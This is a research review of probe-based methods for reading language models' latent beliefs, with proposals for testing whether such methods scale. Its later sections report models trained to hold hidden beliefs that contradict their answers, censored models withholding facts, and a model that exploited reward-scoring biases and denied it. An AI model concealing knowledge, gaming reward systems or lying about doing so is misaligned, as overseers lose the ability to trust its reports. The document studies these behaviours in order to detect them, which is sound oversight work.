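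A model can also represent a stated opinion prominently even when its answers don't follow that opinion, and a probe reads the representation. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that a stated opinion reaches the activations of the prompt's last token several layers before the model retrieves its answer. Probes usually read that token, so an unsupervised probe on those layers could find the opinion instead of the answer, which the model hasn't retrieved yet.

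Training may matter as much as size. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared 13 model versions from five lines of development. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, but the tendency to drop an answer when the user objects appeared mainly after later training. ICM and the methods Canavan and colleagues tested use pretrained models, so they inherit this deference to claims in the prompt even if they avoid giving in to objections.

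## Whether there is a stored belief to find

Burns's test can pick out a model's own belief only if the model forms one while reading the statement, and Burns worries that this won't always happen. MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that plays Go and chess, evaluates positions better than any person, but nothing connects its evaluations to sentences. A future language model might likewise use superhuman knowledge to predict text without working out whether a sentence such as "This drug will fail in trials" is true. A probe on that sentence would then find nothing, or only what people would say about it.

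### Why a good predictor might track truth

Burns answers by considering a prompt that lists very hard questions with correct answers. He argues that to continue the list well, the model has to infer that the author is reliable, which requires evaluating the earlier answers.

Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that the author of a list of yes-or-no answers is always right, and a 90% chance that the author guesses. After five correct answers, the chance of a reliable author should rise to

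$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times (1/2)^5} \approx 0.78$$

The model can make this update only if it compares the five answers with its own knowledge. Otherwise it has no basis for moving from 10%, and it will predict the sixth answer badly.

The argument is convincing for text of this kind, but such text is rare. Most people who write about questions beyond human knowledge are unreliable on them, so a model usually predicts better by working out what the author believes. Burns suggests making up for this with suitable prompts or training. He also points out that for a probe to work, the model only has to consider whether the statement is true, not report its verdict as an honest answer would require.

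Even so, the argument doesn't establish how the model represents its verdict. A model could check each answer by working out its own and comparing the two, using different computations for chemistry and for chess. It need not represent the results along one direction that a linear probe could find.

### What would make an internal state a belief

Some researchers doubt that the word "belief" fits language models. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan separates the bare model, which generates likely continuations of text, from the larger dialogue system that contains it, and argues that talk of beliefs can make sense only for the whole system. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that this is a claim about when the word is appropriate, and that he ties the idea of belief to behaviour.

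Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system reaches it. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. A model trained only to predict text might track truth for the same reason, so they treat whether models have beliefs as largely an empirical question. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for counting an internal state as a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

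| Requirement | What it asks for | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Compare it with known answers |
| Coherence | Negations, rewordings and combinations of statements get credences that fit together | Compare the credences with one another |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding the state works for every subject | Train a probe on some subjects and test it on others |
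| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write | Alter the state and see whether the output changes as it should |

A probe's results can provide evidence for the first three requirements, but only on the statements that researchers choose. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with properties such as "true and easy to verify online". Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters, using only affirmative statements. At the last layer, accuracy was 83% on scientific facts and 41% on negated versions of those facts. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53%.

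Coherence is easier to test because it needs no labels, but it can also mislead. When Levinstein and Herrmann ran CCS on statements and their negations, the loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average credence was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting each group's average didn't prevent this, probably because these probes had a hidden layer and could separate groups with equal averages.

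Probe results alone can't show that a model uses the credences a probe extracts. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his advice. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle believes the opposite and trades on it. Similarly, a probe can turn information in the activations into accurate credences that don't affect what the model does.

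To test whether a model uses a representation of truth, researchers have to intervene on its activations. One method is to push the activations for a true statement towards "false" and see whether the model then calls the statement false. However, a direction that only makes the model more likely to output the word "False" would also pass this test. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a harder test, in which the model has to recommend something to carry in the rain. If a researcher pushes the activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should stop recommending an umbrella.

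Even a representation of popular opinion could meet all four requirements, including use, since it helps a model predict human writing.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because its behaviour offered little evidence in 2024, but behaviour has since become more informative. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, three prompts asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, which they interpreted as the model's credence, from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group. For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order.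 Weaker models were much less predictable.

A single direct request for a probability captured over 90% of this predictive performance in the best models. The strongest models also acted consistently when the same choice was presented in different forms. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking at any credence above one third, and these models started taking it at roughly that credence. Weaker models often required better odds for a bet than for an equivalent decision.

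By this behavioural standard, capable models have beliefs and mostly state them when asked. But a model that consistently answered as a mistaken person would, and acted on those answers, would get the same score. The method measures the belief a model expresses, and latent knowledge matters most when it differs from that belief.

### Truth directions that move

The evidence on uniformity is less favourable. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The statements they tested ranged from single facts to arithmetic and counting, which take several steps to check. The figures here are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

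The results depend heavily on the layer. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other statements of that form. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was near zero, so it ranked nearly every false one above the true ones. It began to work on both kinds of statement in the middle layers. Two researchers who each examined one layer could therefore disagree about whether the model has a general truth direction. Arithmetic has no good direction until later still, presumably because the model has to compute the result first.

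Instructions can also change the truth direction that a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth direction with these instructions was almost at right angles to the one without them. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original. One explanation is that at "Answer:" the probe detects the word the model is about to output, rather than a judgment the model forms whenever it processes a statement. But the instructions made some probes more general. Probes trained on sums with two operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts with instructions, although they transferred poorly without them.

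The number of steps had the largest effect. One task used statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities, where the model can check each city, had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Most of the decline appeared at three cities, although longer lists required no new kind of knowledge. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

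The next table shows how much of the variation in the layer 25 activations lay along the truth direction, and how much lay along the most variable direction perpendicular to it.

| Statement | Truth direction | Most variable other direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Counting among five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| One arithmetic operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
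| Three arithmetic operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

These figures suggest that methods that reward variance, such as CRC and VINC-S, could easily miss the direction a supervised probe finds. On sums with one operation, the supervised probe worked well although its direction carried only 1% of the variation. Contrast pairs would help somewhat by removing variation due to the particular numbers in the sum.

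Poulis and colleagues probed only the last token, and their harder statements were also longer. They didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so the models may not have known the results of the hardest sums. They also didn't test larger models or models trained to reason at length, so uniformity could still improve as models become more capable.

### Knowledge that a model reaches only by writing

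Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much a model can work out before it writes something. It can work out much more by writing down intermediate results and reading them again, as the Claude model did when it spent 14 million tokens on 3-SAT. If a model needs to do this to judge a statement, it may be able to find the answer, but it doesn't have the answer when it first reads the statement, so a probe on the statement alone can't detect it.

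Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's credence depends on what it has written. They took 30 cases in each area, had two models write five separate lines of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability five times after each line. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case came from which line of reasoning it had followed. The model's activations at the end of the original question are the same in every run, because randomness enters only when the model samples its next words. A probe at that point gives one credence, but the runs might end at 0.3 or 0.7. At best, the probe could read the model's prediction of where its reasoning will lead.

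This weakens Burns's plan to recognise the model's belief by its confidence on questions that people can't answer. If the answer takes long reasoning, the model's credence on first reading may also be near 0.5, so the test can't distinguish it from human uncertainty. Training a probe on labelled easy questions has a similar problem. A model can often judge an easy statement in a single reading, so the probe may be fitted to a layer and token where the verdict on a hard statement never appears.

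Researchers could wait until the model has finished reasoning, then add "Yes" to one copy of the text and "No" to another, and apply the probe to that pair. But the reasoning usually states a conclusion, which becomes part of the prompt, much like Alice's opinion in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment. An unsupervised probe might only detect whether the last word matches that conclusion. And if the model states its conclusion honestly, people can read it without a probe.

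A more promising use would be to probe each step of an argument, since a model may be able to judge a single step in one reading. But small errors would add up. If a probe judged each of 100 correct steps with 99% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would approve the whole argument only 37% of the time.

### Concealed knowledge and badly calibrated answers

When a model can judge a statement in one reading, a probe is worth using only if it recovers something that the model's answers leave out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that allows this comparison. For each question they collect correct and incorrect answers, score them all, and calculate

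$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

$K$ is essentially an AUROC calculated for one question at a time. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or of calling it "True", while internal scores can use activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one.

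Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a linear probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

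Part of the gap may arise because the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, whereas the external scores had no such training. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) also warn in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that probes on written answers can rely on visible clues. In their tests on conclusions that models wrote, ten features such as length and completeness predicted correctness at least as well as the activations did. The answers in Gekhman and colleagues' study are mostly short names, which leave less room for such clues.

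To exclude those clues, Villuri and colleagues had models judge conclusions by answering only "YES" or "NO". Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed from the premises, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. Qwen3 0.6B answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe tested on new logical structures had an AUROC of 0.96.

Most of this apparently concealed knowledge was already in the output. The margin, which is the model's score for "YES" as the next word minus its score for "NO", had an AUROC of 0.89. The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero. A small example with invented margins shows how a model can rank conclusions well and still get half of them wrong.

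| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 4 | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 6 | YES | 2 | YES |
| Valid | 5 | YES | 1 | YES |
| Invalid | 3 | YES | −1 | NO |
| Invalid | 2 | YES | −2 | NO |

Subtracting one fixed number from Qwen's margins raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Choosing the number so that half the answers were "YES" worked just as well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they centred the margins on zero.

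Villuri and colleagues therefore distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be no better than chance.

| Reason | Ranking by margin | Ranking by probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad calibration | good | good | Moving the threshold |
| Concealment | poor | good | Access to the activations |
| No detectable knowledge | poor | poor | Neither of these |

Bad calibration that adds the same number to every score can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. If the gap isn't due to the probe's training, it is closer to concealment. "Concealment" here means only that the information doesn't reach the output, and doesn't imply an intention to hide it.

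The two larger Qwen models in the main comparison had much less to gain from a probe.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50% | 93% | 85% |
| Accuracy with a corrected threshold | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's written answers were worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's because 113 of them contained neither "YES" nor "NO". The probe's advantage over the margin fell from 0.076 to 0.008, though by then both scores were near the maximum. The probe corrected about two thirds of the pairs that the margin ranked in the wrong order in the smallest model, and roughly 40% in the largest. So probes may remain useful where mistakes are serious, even if they rarely change an answer.

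The probe partly detected plausibility rather than logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.82. For invalid conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom, the AUROC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so the model was to some extent checking conclusions against the premises.

They also gave the smallest model a task with no such clues, judging where an ant would end up after a series of moves. With two or three moves, the AUROC was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe. With four to six, it was 0.54 and 0.58, so there was almost nothing to find. On the logic task, letting the same model write out up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy to 90%, about what the probe achieved without any. A probe can therefore sometimes replace written reasoning, but only when the model reaches a verdict without it.

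None of these models had learned to hide what it knew. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, including two activation probes. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. Cooney also tested 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradicted their answers. Both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 82%, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. One possible reason for the difference is that a prompt that leads a model to lie leaves signs of the lie in the activations, which a detector can pick up without reading any belief. If so, detectors could get better at catching prompted lies as models become more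 capable, without getting better at reading beliefs that models have learned to conceal.

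## Experiments that would show whether elicitation scales

A score that rises with model size, as the scores of Cooney's lie detectors did, doesn't show which part of a method works better in more capable models. To test a claim about one mechanism, researchers need to run the method with and without it in models of different sizes and see whether the difference in score grows.

### One probe recipe across one model family

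VINC-S suits this purpose because each of its four terms has its own weight. Researchers could take pretrained models of at least five sizes from one family and fit the probe to each model on the same statements and paraphrases, once with the paraphrase penalty and once without. They could then do the same with the label term.

The models should all be at the same stage of training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training changes how a model's truth directions relate to one another, and moves sycophantic lying further from other kinds of untruth. Comparing a small pretrained model with a large chatbot would therefore mix the effect of post-training with the effect of size.

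For model $m$, let $C_m$ be the AUROC of a probe trained on true labels, which serves as the ceiling. The benefit of a term is then

$$B_m = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_m(\text{with the term}) - \mathrm{AUROC}_m(\text{without it})}{C_m - 0.5}$$

The claim is that $B_m$ rises with capability. The next table shows how it could fall while every score improves. The results are invented.

| Model | Ceiling | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Benefit |
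|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 3.3 points |
| Medium | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 2.6 points |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 2.2 points |

The penalized probe recovers 63% of the available knowledge in the small model and 73% in the large one. But the penalty contributes less in the large model, so these results would count against the idea that it works better in more capable models.

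The same penalty weight can have a large effect in one model and a negligible one in another, depending on how much activations vary within clusters compared with between them. Researchers should therefore try several weights, but decide beforehand which one they will use to judge whether elicitation scales. Five paraphrase weights and five label weights in five models make 125 probes, and at the usual 5% threshold about six of 125 comparisons would look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes software that corrects for this across all the comparisons, including any a researcher might prefer to leave out.

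The study should also test the argument's premises directly. Supervised probes can find the truth direction and some of its rivals, such as the directions for popular belief and for how natural an answer sounds. Researchers can then measure the variance within paraphrase clusters along each direction, relative to the model's overall variance. There is reason to expect the penalty to help more in larger models only if the gap in this relative variance between the rivals and truth widens with model size.

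To test the label term, people should label only easy questions, and the probe should be tested on hard ones. It would help to fit the probe twice, once with the labellers' mistakes left in and once with them corrected. If probes on stronger models are more likely to follow the labellers, the difference between the two versions will grow with model size.

### Choices that can produce a false result

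Suppose the AUROCs of random directions in a model have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Choosing the better sign for each direction raises the average to about 0.54. Also choosing the best of 32 layers could raise it to about 0.62 if the layers were independent, even though the directions are still random. The study should therefore put random directions through the same procedure as the real probes, and it should not use the true answers to the test questions to choose the sign, layer or weights.

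Canavan and colleagues included both random probes and a supervised ceiling. However, they chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC, and the layer where CCS did best on ordinary math problems. A fairer way to choose both would use only labels that supervisors could supply. One of EleutherAI's rules comes close. It picks the earliest layer where a probe reaches 95% of its best improvement over guessing, measured on the kind of questions used for training. If the sign chosen with labels on easy questions is wrong for hard ones, an AUROC of 0.65 becomes 0.35, and the study should report 0.35.

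Refitting a probe can also create differences that have little to do with the model. Jayabahu tested one Llama model with 14 different system prompts. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Researchers can't use one frozen probe across model sizes, because each model has its own activations. They can instead refit each probe many times on different samples of statements and report the spread of results.

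All paraphrases of a statement should be on the same side of the train-test split, or the probe could succeed by recognising facts from its training data. The test should also use new kinds of wording, since Zolfaghari's probe did little better than guessing on reworded questions.

EleutherAI always averages scores over paraphrases at test time, which hides most of the variation that the penalty is meant to reduce. The main test should instead score one wording at a time, keeping only the subtraction within each contrast pair. A second test, with averaging but no penalty, would show whether averaging is a simpler way to get the same effect.

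Some of what a probe detects may be available without the activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over prompt features. *Before the Choice* (2026) used a probe to look for traces of the option a model had not chosen. The probe was right on 2% of 293 test pairs, while a baseline that used the text and the model's choice was right on about 20%. A scaling study needs similar baselines, one using only the text and one using the model's output probabilities.

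### How many statements and models

EleutherAI's best VINC-S settings had an average AUROC of 0.648 on the models trained to make errors for Bob, compared with 0.63 for a difference-in-means probe. To judge a gain of 0.018, researchers need to know how much an AUROC varies with the choice of statements. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for this in a paper on medical scans. For an AUROC of $a$, measured on $n_T$ true and $n_F$ false statements, the standard error is

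$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a) + (n_T - 1)(Q_1 - a^2) + (n_F - 1)(Q_2 - a^2)}{n_T\, n_F}}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random true statements both score above a random false one, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random true statement scores above two random false ones. Hanley and McNeil suggest approximating them by

$$Q_1 = \frac{a}{2-a}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2a^2}{1+a}$$

At $a = 0.63$ these are 0.460 and 0.487. With 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, the standard error is about 0.012. If researchers tested the two probes on separate samples of this size, the difference between the probes would have a standard error of 0.017, so a gain of 0.018 would be only about one standard error.

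Testing both probes on the same statements works much better. If a sample happens to contain unusually easy statements, both AUROCs go up and the difference between them hardly changes. With a correlation of $r$ between the errors in the two AUROCs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}$$

The table applies this to the gain of 0.018. The last column gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

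| Correlation $r$ | SE of the difference with 1,000 of each | Gain in standard errors | Statements of each kind needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate samples) | 0.017 | 1.0 | 5,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 1.5 | 2,900 |
| 0.9 | 0.0055 | 3.3 | 580 |

Two probes that differ in only one weight will often give similar scores, so a high correlation is plausible. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), gives a table for estimating $r$ from the correlations between scores.

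The scaling claim is harder to test because it concerns a difference between two gains. Suppose $r$ is 0.9 within each model and errors in different models are independent. Researchers would then need about 3,700 true and 3,700 false statements to have the same 80% chance of detecting a 0.01 increase in the gain from one model to another.

Paraphrases of a statement don't count as separate statements in these experiments. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analyzed a test of 250 math questions, each in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 versions as independent and 1.62 points when he accounted for the correlation between versions of the same question. The 2,500 versions therefore gave only about as much precision as 700 independent questions. Paraphrases in one language could easily be more alike than translations. *A Calibrated Instrument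 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by estimating the error from resamples of whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

Testing whether a term's benefit grows with model size requires several models, however many statements the experiment uses. If the benefit were unrelated to size, it would still be larger in the bigger of two models half the time. It would rise at every step one time in six with three models, and one time in 120 with five. Most of the evidence on scaling so far compares two or three sizes. Even a clear trend across five models could hold only in their family, so researchers would have to repeat the study in other families.

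### Questions that human opinion can't answer

To separate truth from popular belief, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the model can't get from what people say. The most useful are those that people confidently get wrong. On these, a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the popular answer add up to 1, as in Jayabahu's game, so an AUROC above 0.5 for the truth means that the probe follows truth more than opinion.

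Questions about future events are easy to collect. Researchers can record a probe's scores now, grade them once the outcomes are known, and compare them with human forecasts. The main weakness is that the outcomes can take years to arrive. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, released a set of questions that resolves in 2028, when today's models will be long out of date. Many events are also unpredictable, so even a supervised probe may score close to 0.5.

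Testing on past events avoids the wait but risks contamination, because the model may have read about the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement by the US central bank. If its training text covers 2022, it can remember that inflation rose without inferring anything from the statement. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that cleaning the test data can't remove outcomes already stored in a model's weights. This is especially serious in a scaling study, because larger models probably remember more of their training text, so contamination could look like better elicitation. *Reading or Remembering?* proposes comparing versions of a model with known cutoff dates, to see whether they do better on outcomes that their training text could have included.

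Board games provide exact answers without a wait. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, so researchers can produce any number of statements such as "White can force a win here". They could select positions that strong players misjudge, for example because the side with more pieces can only draw. But finding the right answer may take a long search that a language model doesn't carry out while reading. If the supervised ceiling is near 0.5, there is no knowledge for a probe to find, and researchers learn nothing about elicitation from the test. A method that works on chess might also fail on ordinary claims about the world.

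Mathematical statements since settled by machine-checked proof are closer to the problem ARC had in mind, because experts can be confidently wrong about them. For example, OpenAI's computer-checked proof showed in October 2026 that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Researchers would use models whose training ended before the proof appeared. But such surprises are rare, and with 50 true and 50 false statements, an AUROC of 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.056, which is barely enough to distinguish the probe from guessing. Researchers could generate thousands of smaller statements and settle them with a prover, but people hold no mistaken beliefs about most of these, and the false ones may look odd. Each statement's wording also has to match the formal version that the computer checked.

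Obscure statistics would provide more data. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) describes probes on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The probes needed only a few dozen labelled examples and often estimated economic statistics better than the models' written answers did. Few people have an opinion about such figures. But the figures may be in the training text, so this tests recall more than knowledge that people don't have.

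### Models trained to withhold what they know

None of these questions tests whether a probe still works on a model trained not to give the answer. Chinese developers train their models to censor certain political topics, so researchers can test this on existing models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 test questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, with more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention.

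Over ten attempts at each question, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 26% of the facts about censored topics. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to those topics, it gave 73%. The training examples didn't contain the added facts, so they must have come from the model.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways of detecting false answers. They showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well as this questioning on the 8-billion-parameter model, but worse on the 32-billion-parameter model. A probe is therefore useful here only if it detects false answers better than asking the model directly.

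This is a good test of whether a probe can ignore an official position, but not of whether it works on questions humans can't answer. The facts are widely known outside China, so a probe that tracked foreign opinion would pass. GPT-4.1-mini produced the answer key and another model checked it, so it could contain their mistakes. Casademunt and colleagues also chose the probes' layers and training instructions by their performance on evaluation data, including ten development questions on the censored topics. They selected questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which leaves out the most thoroughly censored ones.

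Researchers can make sure outsiders don't know the answer by inventing it. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up biases in a system for scoring answers, and to deny doing so. One bias favoured answers that mentioned countries' populations. Dietz and colleagues trained an add-on that makes the model review its own answers honestly. It flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias, while the original Llama model, which had never learned about the biases, flagged 46.1%.

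The original model's 46.1% shows how much an outsider can detect from the text alone, and a study of probes could use the same comparison. The weakness is that knowledge the researchers add through a short period of extra training may be easier to find than knowledge acquired in pretraining. How easy it is to find could also change with model size for reasons that don't apply to knowledge from pretraining.

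### Checks that need no correct answers

Some questions have no known answer at all, but a set of answers can still be impossible. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define a check by two conditions, $P$ and $Q$. Whenever the inputs satisfy $P$, the true answers must satisfy $Q$:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(y_1, y_2, \dots)$$

For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a statement and its negation, their credences must add up to 1. When a model's answers violate $Q$, at least one is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

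Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any person. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, but Leela's evaluations of the original and transformed boards, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the program search eight times as many positions made such failures three to seven times rarer. A search designed to expose failures found up to nine times more of them than random sampling did, so passing a random test is only weak evidence of consistency.

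They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts. The table shows how often the answers violated a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, they instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
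| Steady change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The stronger model was more consistent on every check, but only slightly on Bayes' rule, which relates four probabilities. The instructions reduced violations of the rule they were about but didn't help with the other two. This matters for VINC-S because it rewards negation consistency and paraphrase invariance directly, so good results on those two checks would show only that the fitting worked. Researchers should test the probe on rules it wasn't fitted to, such as Bayes' rule.

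A violation puts a lower limit on the error. Let $p$ and $q$ be the credences in a statement and its negation, and let $t$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$|p - t| + |q - (1 - t)| \;\ge\; |p + q - 1|$$

If the two credences are 0.7 and 0.5, their errors must add up to at least 0.2. When the credences are consistent, this minimum is zero, but the errors can still be any size. Passing every check is necessary for the credences to be entirely correct, but not sufficient. A probe that always gives 0.5 passes the negation and paraphrase checks, and so does one that consistently reports a popular misconception. Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a model just because it passes such checks.

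### Results for and against each claim

The results in this table would have to hold across several model families, on questions that the people who supplied the labels couldn't answer.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase invariance helps more in stronger models | The penalty's benefit grows, and so does the gap in wording sensitivity between rival features and truth | The benefit is flat or falls, or averaging works as well without the penalty |
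| Negation consistency helps more in stronger models | The consistency term's benefit grows even when another feature is prominent | Probes keep following the prominent feature at every size |
| Human labels carry further in stronger models | Easy labels recover a growing share of the ceiling, and probes copy fewer of the labellers' mistakes | The share is flat or falls, or probes copy more of the mistakes |
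| A model's own labels improve with capability | They recover a growing share of what true labels achieve, including where people are confidently wrong | Stronger models settle more firmly on the popular answer |
| The probe reads the model's own belief | It favours truth where people are wrong, and changing the activations along its direction changes the model's decisions | It does no better than a probe for popular opinion, or the model's decisions don't depend on it |

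A study that finds no growth counts against a claim only if it could have detected growth large enough to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends deciding in advance how large a difference matters, and first comparing two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference. Suppose researchers decide that growth matters only if the benefit increases by at least one point between the smallest and largest models. An interval estimate of −0.2 to 0.4 points would rule out the claim, while one of −2 to 3 points would leave it open.

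The same threshold excludes gains that are real but too small to matter. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to information from the model's output raised AUROC by 0.0016 in one case and 0.0596 in another. Both gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only the larger one would make much difference to someone deciding which answers to trust.
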